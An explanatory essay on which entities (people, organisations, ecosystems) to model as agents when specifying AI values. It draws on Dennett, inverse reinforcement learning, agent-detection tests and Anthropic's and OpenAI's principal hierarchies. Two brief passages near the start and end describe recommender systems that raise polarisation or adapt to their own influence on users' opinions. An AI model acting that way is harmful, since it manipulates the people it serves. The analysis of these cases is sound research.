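# Which entities to treat as agents when specifying an AI system's values

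## What does it mean to model something as an agent, and why decide this before specifying values?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to pursue. Part of this work is value specification, which means stating the values an AI system should serve or setting up a process by which the system learns them. Both require first deciding whose values those are. The usual answer is individual people. But people also talk about what a company or a nation wants, or even what a forest is trying to do after a fire, and economists, philosophers and computer scientists have developed ways to model things other than people as agents with their own goals. The question is which entities a value specification should model this way.

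Suppose an AI system manages a river by opening and closing the gates to the irrigation canals. Ten farmers want the water diverted to their fields, and twelve townspeople want it left in the river. The farmers also belong to a cooperative, an irrigation company and a growers' association. Whoever writes the system's specification has to list the parties, and several lists look reasonable. One names only the twenty-two people. Another adds the three farm organisations, the town and the river ecosystem, for a total of twenty-seven, and so includes the farmers both individually and through their organisations. Because the two sides are close in number, the choice of list can decide where the water goes.

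To model something as an agent is to explain what it does by the goals it pursues and the beliefs it acts on. *Aligned with Whom* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) calls an entity an agent if it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals. For example, a driver who sees someone walking straight toward a crosswalk does better to infer that the person means to cross than to calculate from their leg movements where they will be in four seconds. Under this definition, profit-seeking businesses, universities, governments and many robots are agents. Whether an entity counts as an agent also depends on the situation, so a robot may be an agent while it is working but a piece of metal when it is on its way to the scrapyard.

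The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for treating a system as a rational holder of beliefs and desires and predicting what such a holder would do next. The alternative is to treat the system as what *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) calls a device, whose outputs follow from its inputs by a rule that mentions no goal. The paper borrows three examples from Dennett. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain the curve of its path, which Newton's physics predicts directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the temperature is too low" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. A program that plays the board game go is easier to describe as an agent. A mechanical description would need an enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts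 well, even if the program only reacts to the board and never looks ahead. *Agents and Devices* turns this comparison into a calculated probability that a system is an agent.

Some philosophers require more than useful predictions before they count something as an agent. On Christian List's account, as summarised in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026), an agent must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on both. A growers' association might easily meet Korinek and Balwit's criterion, but we would have to inspect how it reaches decisions to tell whether it meets List's.

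Once something counts as an agent, the next step is to attribute a value function to it, which rates outcomes from worse to better. In the simplest case this is only a ranking, such as a farmer preferring a wet field to a dry one, or a townsperson preferring a full river to a low one. Economists often go further and assign each outcome a number, using a utility function, but Korinek and Balwit note that not every ranking allows this. The agent must be able to compare any two outcomes, and her preferences must not run in a circle or jump abruptly when outcomes change by tiny amounts. For example, a townsperson might care first about how much water stays in the river, and consider her water bill only when choosing between options with exactly the same flow. Her ranking is clear, but if flow and bill can vary smoothly, no utility function can reproduce it. Real people also have conflicting goals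 whose weights shift over time, and their behaviour may not fit any utility function. This matters when comparing people with organisations and ecosystems, because people fit the model imperfectly too.

In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards, "value function" instead means a forecast of the total reward a system can expect from a given situation onward if it acts in a given way. Orseau and colleagues write a version that amounts to V = E[u + γV′], where u is the reward now, V′ is the value at the next step, γ is a discount factor below 1, and E is the average over what might happen. Suppose the river manager earns a reward of 1 for every day the fields are wet, and γ is 0.9. If the fields stay wet forever, the value is 10. If they stay dry for three days and are wet ever after, the value is 7.29, although today's reward is zero. What a farmer cares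 about corresponds to u, while V also depends on the weather and on how the gates behave.

### Goals, standing and instructions

The word "agent" combines three questions that a specification has to separate. The first, a descriptive question, is whether the entity behaves as if it pursued goals. The second is whether it has moral standing, meaning that it matters for its own sake, so that others can owe it something directly. The third is whether the AI system should act on the entity's instructions or wishes. If so, the entity is a principal.

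A chess program behaves as if it pursued a goal, so an opponent can predict its next move by assuming that it wants to win. On almost any view, this is the only sense in which it is an agent. Switching it off in the middle of a game doesn't wrong it, and nobody would give it authority over how a river is managed.

A newborn matters for its own sake if anyone does, but it issues no instructions, and an observer can predict most of what it does from reflexes without crediting it with beliefs or plans. The case is less clear than the chess program, since a hungry newborn does seem to want something. The law has long dealt with a similar gap. Fourie separates legal personhood, the status of being able to hold rights and duties, from legal agency, the ability to create, change or end them by one's own acts, which newborns don't fully have. A corporation has both, since it can own property, sign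 contracts and sue in its own name. But lawmakers can confer legal personhood on whatever they choose, so having it doesn't settle whether a corporation matters for its own sake.

The irrigation company becomes a principal when it licenses the river manager and starts sending it instructions. It is still a principal in a week when its engineers order the gates open, its accountants order them shut, and no single goal would predict what the company does next. The licence also doesn't show that the company matters in its own right, beyond its owners, workers and customers. A healthy adult who uses the system herself gives it instructions, has goals that help predict what she does, and matters in her own right, which may be why a single word has seemed enough for all three conditions.

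Economists also use "agent" to mean whoever carries out a task that someone else, the principal, delegates. Korinek and Balwit admit that this overloads the word. The river manager is the irrigation company's agent in the economist's sense, and the company may be an agent in the sense of having goals.

An entity's role in the design depends on whether it is modeled as having goals, has moral standing, or is a principal. If the growers' association behaves as though it had goals, the river manager can use them to forecast how the association will react to a dry summer, but that gives the manager no reason to serve those goals. If the fish have moral standing, the specification should include their interests, meaning whatever makes things go better or worse for the fish themselves, either as something to weigh or as a limit on what the system may do. Some person has to judge what those interests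 are, because the fish cannot give instructions. A principal needs a channel for instructions and a rule for what happens when two principals disagree. Moving from one of these roles to another requires a separate argument. For example, an ecosystem's recovery after floods doesn't by itself show that it wants to recover, and wanting to recover wouldn't by itself show that the river manager owes it water. The ecosystem may deserve water for other reasons, such as that fish can suffer or that townspeople love the river.

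### Why the list comes first

Korinek and Balwit divide the handing over of a task to an AI system into three steps. The principal works out her goals, she conveys them to the system, and the system turns them into actions. Errors can enter at every step, but the procedure cannot begin until someone has named the principal, and Korinek and Balwit acknowledge that up to that point they have not said who it is. They then distinguish direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals whatever the effects on others, from social alignment, in which it pursues goals consistent with those of society. In their example, a developer builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network, finds that it sharply increases political polarisation, and carries on. The system is directly aligned, because it does what its operator wants, but it is not socially aligned.

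This distinction is useful, but it leaves the framing question unanswered because Korinek and Balwit define social alignment by two different targets, the broader goals of society and the welfare of everybody the system affects. A designer who aims at the goals of society has to assume that society has some, while one who aims at everybody's welfare needs only the individuals and a method of aggregation, that is, of combining their values into one. In the river valley, the first designer would have to find out what the valley as a whole wants, while the second would start from the twenty-two people and then decide whether the fish count too.

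Learning values from behaviour does not solve the problem either. Inverse reinforcement learning methods take a record of what an agent did and infer the rewards it was probably seeking. As Orseau and colleagues point out, being able to infer an agent's intentions does not determine whether to treat a system as an agent in the first place. Suppose an engineer gives such a method ten years of the town's decisions about water. It would return a reward function for "the town" whether the decisions came from a settled policy or from two factions taking turns in office. The output would look much the same in both cases, so an engineer who had assumed a single agent would find little in it to suggest she was wrong.

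### Whom Anthropic and OpenAI already name

Developers of large AI models have already made choices of this kind in public documents that they use to shape their models' behavior. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* sets out the values and conduct that the company wants from its Claude models. Anthropic introduced it in January 2026 in a post, *Claude’s new constitution*, and expects to keep revising it. The constitution defines principals as those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf Claude should act. The three current types are Anthropic, operators (the companies and individuals who build products on Claude) and users. Claude should generally trust them in that order, but the order is not strict, because operators cannot turn Claude against users' basic interests.

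Under Anthropic's rules, a party's role in the conversation decides whether it is an operator or a user, whatever kind of entity it is. An organisation can therefore be a principal with no test of whether it has coherent goals. A copy of Claude can also be a principal when it directs other copies. But Anthropic does distinguish between operators and users in its list of what helpfulness requires, where it asks Claude to respect an operator's right to make reasonable product decisions and to attend to users' wellbeing.

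Anthropic distinguishes Claude's principals from those whose interests Claude should only weigh, such as third parties in a conversation. If Claude negotiates for one person, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing the other side's interests. Anthropic wants Claude's work to be good for society and the world as well as for its principals, but society cannot instruct Claude, so it belongs in the second group. Anthropic's list of the parties to a conversation covers humans, other AI agents and inputs such as documents and search results, but not animals or ecosystems. A sensor's count of the fish would be one of these inputs, which Anthropic tells Claude to treat as information. The fish could still be among those whose interests Claude should weigh, since Anthropic mentions third parties in a conversation only as an example of that group.

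OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. OpenAI presented the current version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. It replaced a version dated 18 August, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). The division of roles resembles Anthropic's. OpenAI writes the document and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports. The model is supposed to understand what users, developers and OpenAI "intend and value", in the words of CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. This treats a company as having values, as an individual user does, without any argument that companies have them.

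OpenAI has been more explicit than Anthropic about what its models should not try to do for society. In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI explained that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal and that it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. The October text, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), similarly warns that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides "what future society should choose". OpenAI is treating society here as something that makes its own choices, which the model should not make for it. Mowshowitz, a writer who compared the new version with the old, finds the order of authority essentially unchanged but regrets that OpenAI dropped a section on loving humanity.

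Like Anthropic, OpenAI gives consideration to parties without authority, and its wording doesn't define precisely who they are. The 27 October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) refers to preventing serious harm "to users or others". In the 2026 version, one of the five organising values is care, which Newsroom America describes as attention to the circumstances of "those affected". Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes it as care for the people affected. A fish that dies when the gates open is affected but is not a person, so the first description covers it and the second does not. Another change could also affect how the fish is treated. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI moved the duty to control and communicate side effects down to a level at which users can explicitly override it, although the separate principle of minimising harm remains.

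If the river manager ran under Anthropic's rules, the contract would determine each party's role. If the irrigation company builds the system and the farmers use it through an app, the company is the operator, the farmers are users, and the townspeople are third parties. If a farmer pastes in a letter from the growers' association, the letter is a document, and Claude takes any demands in it into account as information. If the town commissions the system instead, the town is the operator, the townspeople are users, and the farmers are third parties, even though nobody's views about water have changed. A buyer who wants to serve the whole valley has to write the rest of the specification herself. Being the operator doesn't help her decide whether the cooperative, the company and the association each have a value function, or whether only the ten farmers behind them do.

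Anthropic might answer that Claude can judge such things case by case, since Anthropic generally prefers cultivating good judgment to laying down rules. But it also grants that rules are more transparent and predictable. This matters to the farmers and the townspeople, because if the system decides for itself whether the growers' association counts as an agent, they may not find out until the gates move.

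## Is there a fact about whether something is an agent?

If *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) is right, an engineer can't settle whether the growers' association is an agent just by watching what it does. The paper defines agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, and argues that nobody can measure this capacity without first making several choices that the system itself doesn't determine. Together these choices form a reference frame, or frame. The same system can be an agent in one frame and not in another.

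Abel and colleagues split Barandiaran and colleagues' 2009 definition of an agent into four conditions. To be an agent, a system must have a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt what it does to pursue that goal. A household thermostat shows how each condition depends on a choice.

### Four choices behind one thermostat

An observer has to draw a boundary around a system before she can ask anything else about it. She might include only the thermostat on the wall, or add the heater, or add the person who turns the dial too. If she includes the person, the system picks its own temperature; otherwise, it works toward a temperature that someone outside it picked.

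Drawing boundaries is hard even in very simple worlds. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, found no accepted formal way to pick out entities in simulated worlds where the same basic law holds everywhere. Methods that pick out shapes moment by moment usually fail when two similar shapes collide, because they provide no way to determine which of the earlier shapes, if either, has survived. Biehl's own proposal counts a pattern as an entity when every part of it makes every other part more probable, but he notes that soap bubbles pass this test too. If the cooperative and the growers' association merged, an observer would have the same difficulty determining which of them, if either, still existed.

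The system must also be the source of its actions. A bird flapping its wings is the source of its movement, while a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball is not. Abel and colleagues point to work by Kenton and colleagues on finding agents in causal models, where what counts as an agent depends on which variables the modeller includes. If a model of the thermostat contains only the room's temperature and the heater, then the cold switches the heater on, and the thermostat seems no more the source of its action than the wall. If the model also includes the dial setting, the same cold room produces different results at different settings, so part of the cause lies inside the thermostat.

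The condition of having a goal is too easy to meet, because any system that produces outputs can be described as pursuing one. Abel and colleagues imagine a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees. One could say that its goal is a room at 20 degrees, but one could also say that a rock's goal is to convince everyone that it is a rock. To dismiss the rock's goal as meaningless, an observer needs a rule, not found in the behaviour itself, about which goals count, such as Dennett's rule that talk of goals has to be useful.

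Whether a thermostat adapts depends on which changes count as adapting. It turns the heater on at 18 degrees and off at 21, so its output changes with its input. But it follows the same rule all winter, so an observer who reserves "adaptive" for systems that change their rules would say it never adapts. She would call a thermostat adaptive only if it learned, for instance, the household's habits.

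Abel and colleagues describe this as a philosophical argument, and they give no formal proof or exact definition of a frame. They call the choices arbitrary, but their argument shows only that each condition requires a choice and that several choices are plausible. Some of those choices might still be better than others. They leave open how to choose a frame, though they suggest that predictive or explanatory power might be one guide.

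Being relative to a frame also doesn't make agency a matter of opinion. A boat drifting down a river moves at three kilometres an hour relative to the bank and at zero relative to the water. Both figures are facts, and everyone who measures relative to the same thing will get the same figure. Similarly, whether the thermostat is an agent could have a definite answer once an observer has fixed the boundary, the variables and the standards for goals and adaptation. The comparison is imperfect because physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, and nobody has such rules for agency.

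Some recent accounts try to ground agency in the system itself. *A Matter of Time* (2026) starts from the way living things continually rebuild the structures that keep them going, and treats goal-directedness as a bias toward staying viable. Agency then requires the system to anticipate changes and adjust how it interacts with its surroundings. A thermostat doesn't replace its own worn parts, so it would seem to fail the first requirement, whoever is describing it. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) also favors an account of how a system initiates its own actions over the intentional stance, partly because existing approaches give answers that vary with the level of agency the observer assumes. Both proposals leave less choice about what counts as an agent, but some remains, because the first makes its claims relative to a scale of description and the second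 grants that researchers may disagree about which of its four levels to call "agency".

### Why behaviour does not reveal values

If the engineer chooses a frame in which the growers' association is an agent, she still has to find its value function, and its behaviour doesn't determine that either. A constant value function, which gives every outcome the same score, fits any behaviour because it makes every choice equally good. Abel and colleagues trace this result to Russell and Ng's early work on inverse reinforcement learning.

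An engineer can rule out the constant function by assuming that the association cares about something. The deeper difficulty is that real agents make mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person using a reward function R, which scores what the person does in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation. The planner contains the person's skill, bias and carelessness. An observer sees only the policy π and must infer a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

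Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because the planner can ignore the reward function and always output that policy. They also assume that the observer already knows the whole policy and how the environment works. She could therefore predict every action perfectly and still not know what the person wants, and more data can't help her.

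A small example shows how bad this can be. Suppose the growers' association votes to open the gates to the fields every dry summer and to shut them every wet one. The table gives each option's score under two assumptions about what the association wants.

| Summer | Gates | Score if it wants healthy crops | Score if it wants ruined crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Open | +1 | −1 |
| Dry | Shut | −1 | +1 |
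| Wet | Open | −1 | +1 |
| Wet | Shut | +1 | −1 |

On the ordinary reading, the association wants healthy crops and always picks the higher-scoring option, while on the perverse reading it wants ruined crops and always picks the lower-scoring one. Both readings predict the same choice every summer, "open" if it is dry and "shut" if it is wet. But in a dry summer, a river manager that serves the association's values should open the gates on the ordinary reading and shut them on the perverse one.

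If the manager acts on the wrong reading, it loses two points every summer compared with its best option. Tossing a coin loses one point on average under either reading, and no strategy guarantees a smaller loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem of this kind by Everitt and colleagues. Whatever policy an AI system follows, there is some reward function on which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

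The perverse reading is absurd, but preferring simple explanations doesn't exclude it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, the perverse reading is almost as simple as the ordinary one, because flipping two signs, one on the reward function and one on the planner, turns a program for either into a program for the other. This holds for any pair, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what an agent wants from the exact opposite.

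Several useless pairs are among the simplest. In one, the agent values nothing and follows its policy anyway. In another, it gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what it does and 0 for anything else. Neither is much more complex than a description of the behaviour, which any pair has to contain in some form. These results depend on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair has a very short name. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their results to languages that can express a few basic operations briefly.

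They also conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the useless ones, and they support this with examples. To describe a real person's biases, one would have to explain, for instance, why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgments about what is rational also differ between cultures, and sometimes change when a person reconsiders. But the sign-flipping result doesn't depend on this conjecture, and it is enough to show that simplicity alone can't be relied on to find the right values.

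Two pairs of planner and reward function can predict the same behaviour and still lead an AI system to opposite actions. This is because value specification keeps the reward function and discards the planner, so that the system pursues the goal without repeating the planner's mistakes. In physics, too, many combinations of natural laws and starting conditions fit the same observations, and physicists seem to manage by preferring simple ones. But a physicist mostly wants predictions, so two theories that always predict the same thing are equally useful to her.

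Asking the association what it wants doesn't solve the problem either. Its answers are part of its behaviour, and an engineer who relies on them has to assume they are honest and well informed. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's reports of their own values can even change with the order of the questions.

Nobody would accept the perverse reading in practice, but the same gap appears in cases where both readings are believable. Suppose the association has drawn its full allowance of water every year for thirty years, and salt is building up in the soil. It may want good harvests and be short-sighted, or it may want to keep its legal claim to the water, which it would lose by leaving some unused, and be pursuing that goal competently. A river manager that serves the association's interest in harvests should cut the flow, while one that serves its interest in the claim should keep the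 water running.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs what they call normative assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. These can't come from observation alone. People make such assumptions about each other and often agree, which suggests that they share many of them. It is less clear that anyone has comparable assumptions about an irrigation company, let alone a wetland.

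### Many permissible readings

One response is to accept that there are many readings and stop looking for the true one. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) treat the intentional stance as a perspective that an observer may choose to take on a system. They ask only whether the system behaves as if it were an agent, and stay neutral on whether a "true" agent needs something more.

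Their method is to imagine an environment for the system, with a success signal that may occur at each step. If the system's behaviour gives it the best possible chance of at least one success in that environment, an observer may treat the system as wanting that success and believing that it is in that environment. The imagined environment doesn't have to resemble the real one, so the method allows readings beyond those in the table. For example, an association that opens the gates in dry summers could be perfectly rational and want a full river, if it believed that opening the gates fills the river. So even an observer who assumes that a system is perfectly rational can't tell what it values without knowing what it believes.

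McGregor and colleagues prove that every system has at least one such reading. If a system's behaviour contains no randomness, that behaviour is even the only optimal one in some imagined environment, where any deviation would permanently end all hope of success. On this reading, a thermostat switches the heater on at 18 degrees because it believes it would otherwise lose all hope of success. In the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), they use this result to question whether behaviour can separate agents from non-agents even in principle. Orseau and colleagues, who attempt this separation, avoid the difficulty by specifying in advance what each class looks like, which amounts to choosing a frame.

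A reading that fits everything explains very little, and McGregor and colleagues suspect that the all-or-nothing belief would rarely, if ever, help anyone understand a real agent. They acknowledge that their framework doesn't yet provide a way to tell which readings are better. This is a serious gap for anyone choosing whose values to specify, because both the perverse association and the ordinary one count as "permissible".

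An observer who can look inside the system can rule out more readings. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) defines an agent as a system together with an interpretation of it, and requires the interpretation to match how the system's internal states change. If one internal state stands for a certain belief, the state that follows a new observation must stand for that belief, correctly updated. The beliefs can be false as long as they change consistently. For the growers' association, the internal states might be its minutes, forecasts and budgets. If its forecasts show that it knows where the water goes, the observer can rule out the reading on which it opens the gates to fill the river. However, the definition requires exact updating, which no real association would manage.

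### Patterns that other descriptions miss

Dennett accepted that more than one reading can be legitimate, but he didn't think all readings were equally good. In *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991), he proposes that a pattern in some data is real if the data can be described more briefly than by listing them item by item. His simplest example is a grid of 900 black and white dots. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, but if the dots form regular bars with a few stray specks, stating the rule and listing the exceptions takes far fewer. Such a description can exist even if nobody has found it. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, similarly describes Dennett's patterns as regularities that exist objectively, because whether data can be compressed is a mathematical fact.

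Dennett applies this to goals using the Game of Life, a grid of squares that are each on or off. A square's next state depends only on its present state and on how many of its eight neighbours are on. In principle, someone could build a computer out of these squares and have it play chess against itself. An observer who knows only the rule for the squares could predict the game perfectly, but she would have to calculate trillions of squares through hundreds of thousands of steps. An observer who sees that the grid is playing chess can work out the likely next move in her head. She will sometimes be wrong, because the program may play badly, but she has noticed something that the square-by-square description doesn't show. According to *Dennett y el realismo fisicista*, Dennett made the same point earlier about an alien who could compute every local physical cause of human behaviour but would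 still miss something real without the intentional stance.

Dennett contrasts the intentional stance with astrology, which also offers an elaborate system of patterns. Nobody has got rich by betting on astrological predictions, though people have made money by selling them. If an observer can predict the growers' association's votes better, or with less effort, by assuming that it wants healthy crops than by tracking each member, the assumption passes a test that astrology fails. Compression measures and causal experiments can make this test more exact.

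This standard rules out the rock that wants to be taken for a rock, since that goal predicts nothing that the rock's weight and shape don't already predict. It also rules out the thermostat that believes all is lost unless it does exactly what it does, because an observer has to know the behaviour before she can state the belief. But it doesn't rule out the perverse association, a reading that compresses the record almost as well as the ordinary one and yields exactly the same predictions. Compression can therefore show that a system's behaviour has the structure of goal pursuit without showing the goal's direction.

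Dennett concedes that two interpretations of one person can be equally real. Two observers might each predict a woman's choices well over many years, disagree about some important ones, and attribute their own errors to noise. He thinks there may then be no deeper fact about which observer has described her real beliefs, and that the choice between the two descriptions is practical. An interpretation can still be plainly wrong, for instance if its defender has to invent increasingly strange beliefs to explain each new failure. Philosophers dispute how much realism this leaves. *Really Real Patterns* (Millhouse, 2021) finds Dennett's position unclear and proposes a stricter test, on which a system has a pattern only if a short program can translate the system's physical states into that pattern. This would exclude interpretations in which most of the pattern comes from the translation rather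 than from the system.

### What a specification has to state

The ordinary and perverse readings forecast the association's votes equally well, so the engineer can use whichever is convenient for that purpose. But once the manager is supposed to serve the association's values, the choice of reading determines what happens to the water, and the engineer can't make that choice by comparing forecasting records.

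She can still give reasons for preferring one frame to another. A boundary that makes the association's votes predictable is better than one that doesn't, and an interpretation in which growers want their crops to live fits what people know about growers. But others can challenge these reasons only if the specification states the frame. For the growers' association, it might state that the boundary includes the elected board and the staff but not the members, that the relevant variables are the association's votes and water orders, and that a goal counts if it predicts next year's orders better than last year's orders do. It might add that the association is short-sighted about soil but doesn't work against its own aims. A farmer who thinks the board has stopped speaking for the members can then dispute the boundary, and a soil scientist can dispute the claim about short-sightedness. If the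 specification says only that the system will learn what the association wants, the same assumptions will be built into the learning method, where the farmer and the soil scientist are unlikely to find them.

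## How can one test whether a system, or a group, behaves as one agent?

Once an engineer has chosen a boundary, a set of variables and a standard for goal pursuit, she can test whether the growers' association behaves as an agent relative to those choices. The easiest way is to check whether goals explain the association's past behavior better than fixed reactions do. A more demanding way is to change the consequences of its choices and see whether it chooses differently. Groups raise a further problem, because all ten farmers could be agents without the association being one. AI researchers have proposed tests for each of these situations, and the formulas make each test's assumptions easier to see.

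### Comparing explanations of a record

Orseau and colleagues calculate the probability that a system is an agent from a record of its inputs and outputs. The observer first assembles a large collection of devices, meaning rules that turn inputs into outputs. Each rule gives some probability to the outputs she actually saw, and she averages these probabilities, giving more weight to rules she considered more plausible beforehand. Call the result D. She then assembles a collection of goals, works out how an agent with each goal would act, and averages in the same way to get A. If she starts out thinking that agents and devices are equally likely, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, gives

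P(agent | record) = A / (A + D)

Averaging keeps the comparison fair. Anyone who has seen the record can write a rule that reproduces it exactly, but that rule is one of a huge number, so it has little weight in the average and barely raises D.

Because A and D are usually tiny, Orseau and colleagues report their negative logarithms, −ln A and −ln D. Lower scores are better, and each point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The score is also the length, in suitable units, of the message needed to recover the record given that explanation, so an explanation with a lower score compresses the record further.

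One experiment applied the test to a triangle that moves up, down, left or right around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device reacts only to its last move and to what is in the square ahead. With four possible moves and six kinds of square, it can face 24 situations, and there are about 10¹⁴ fixed rules that assign a move to each. The device explanation starts by giving every move a probability of 1/4 in every situation, but these probabilities change quickly as the triangle moves. If the triangle turns left the first time it meets a wall while moving up, the explanation assigns a left turn a probability of 2/5 the next time, and 1/2 the time after that if the triangle turns left again. An agent has the goal of reaching one of the balloons and usually takes a best move towards it, with an unknown rate of mistakes.

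| What the triangle did | Score as a device | Score as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turned whenever it faced a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.49 | 30.30 if it may switch goals, 92.14 if not |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

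The odds are more than 200 million to one that the circling triangle is a device. Guessing each of its 25 moves at random would score about 34.7, which is better than the agent explanation did. For the triangle that went straight to a balloon, the odds are about 940 to one in favour of an agent. The triangle that took 66 steps also counts as an agent, because its balloon was so hard to reach that simple reactions would be unlikely to produce even a clumsy route to it.

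The result in the fifth row depends on whether the observer assumes that agents can change goals. If an agent must keep one goal throughout, half of this journey looks like a mistake and the device explanation wins easily. If an agent may occasionally switch goals, the agent explanation wins just as easily. The growers' association could produce a similar record if its board changed after an election, and an engineer who assumed that its goal stayed the same for thirty years might conclude that it has no goal.

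For random movement, the formula gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device, but only because it allows no third possibility. Random guessing would score about 138.6, which is better than both explanations. Before an engineer draws any conclusion from the odds, she should check that at least one explanation predicts better than a guess.

The result also depends on which candidate goals the test includes. Orseau and colleagues think that describing the wall-following triangle as trying to avoid walls loses its appeal once someone states the rule "turn right at a wall". But their test never compared these two descriptions, because it allowed only four goals, one for each balloon.

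Orseau and colleagues also consider replacing the short lists with all computer programs, giving shorter programs more weight. But the device programs then include one that takes any goal and calculates what an agent with that goal would do. A device explanation can therefore predict anything an agent explanation can, with only a fixed penalty for including that program, so the agent explanation's advantage can never exceed that penalty. Penalising slow programs reduces this problem, but the agent explanation isn't penalised for the time its planning takes, so almost everything might then look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by doubling the penalty for complicated goals. An observer can't tell from the system's behaviour how large the penalty should be, which is one reason they call their definition relative.

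Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) raise two further objections in *Discovering Agents*. First, if a system makes only one yes-or-no choice, the description of its behaviour is already as short as possible, so citing a goal can't shorten it. Second, the test considers only what a system did, which may suit a goal by accident. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as a valve does.

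### Changing what the actions lead to

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. On this definition, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock blocking a water pipe is not an agent, because it would stay where it was even if someone widened the pipe so that water could flow past.

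Their simplest example is a mouse on the middle square of three. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.30. In general, the advantage of choosing right is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which here is 0.4.

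An experimenter now moves the cheese, so that q is 0.1. The advantage of choosing right becomes −0.4, and a mouse that wants cheese will start going left once it has learned of the change. The same happens if she leaves the cheese alone but makes the ice so bad that the mouse usually slips, with p = 0.25. If π is the mouse's policy, and "do" marks a value that the experimenter sets herself, the mouse passes the test because

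π(do(q = 0.9)) ≠ π(do(q = 0.1))

The experimenter has to keep the cheese in its new place over many trials, so that the mouse can learn where it is, and record what the mouse does after it has learned. If she moves the cheese for only one trial, after the mouse has settled on a policy, the mouse's failure to respond shows nothing about its goals.

Kenton and colleagues can also distinguish a system's goals from the means it uses to reach them. They count something as a goal if the system keeps responding to it even after the experimenter has cut off all its further effects. If the mouse's chance of getting the cheese no longer depends on where it stands, the mouse will stop responding to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.

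An association that keeps drawing its full water allowance while its soil turns salty may be after good harvests, or it may be protecting its legal claim to the water. A rule change could help show which. If the authorities announced that leaving water unused would no longer endanger the claim, and the association then drew less, it was probably protecting the claim. If it drew as much as before, the reason might be the harvest or just habit.

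Even this experiment depends on an assumption about how the association responds. An association that wanted ruined crops and always chose badly would change its votes in the same way as one that wanted healthy crops and chose well. Kenton and colleagues exclude the first possibility by assuming that agents always choose what is best for their goals. This is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say every observer needs.

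A thermostat on its own fails the test. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still turn it on whenever the room was cold, making the room colder. But the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its designers together as an agent. They apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. The training process is an agent because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy usually isn't, because it doesn't change after training ends. They conclude that much of the goal-directedness of simple agents often comes from the process that creates them.

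An organisation's rules can work like a thermostat. Suppose the association's by-laws require the staff to open the gates whenever the river gauge falls below one metre, and the staff always comply. If someone re-dug the canals so that opening the gates drained the fields, the staff would still open them, and the association would fail the test over a single week. But if the members changed the by-law at their next annual meeting, the association would pass over several years. The goal that explains this adaptation belongs to the members and the rule together. An engineer who infers a value function from the rule alone recovers what the members wanted when they wrote it. If they have since changed their minds, the river manager will serve a goal they no longer hold.

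How developers build a system can also determine whether it is trying to influence people. Kenton and colleagues discuss a recommendation system whose goal is to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, rather than actual clicks. If the developers fitted the user model to past clicks, a change in how people's opinions respond to recommended content would change the model's predictions and therefore the recommendations. The system would then be adapting to its own influence on people, although earlier researchers had argued that its goal gives it no incentive to shift their opinions. A system whose user model was built in another way need not adapt like this, but the standard diagram is the same for both systems.

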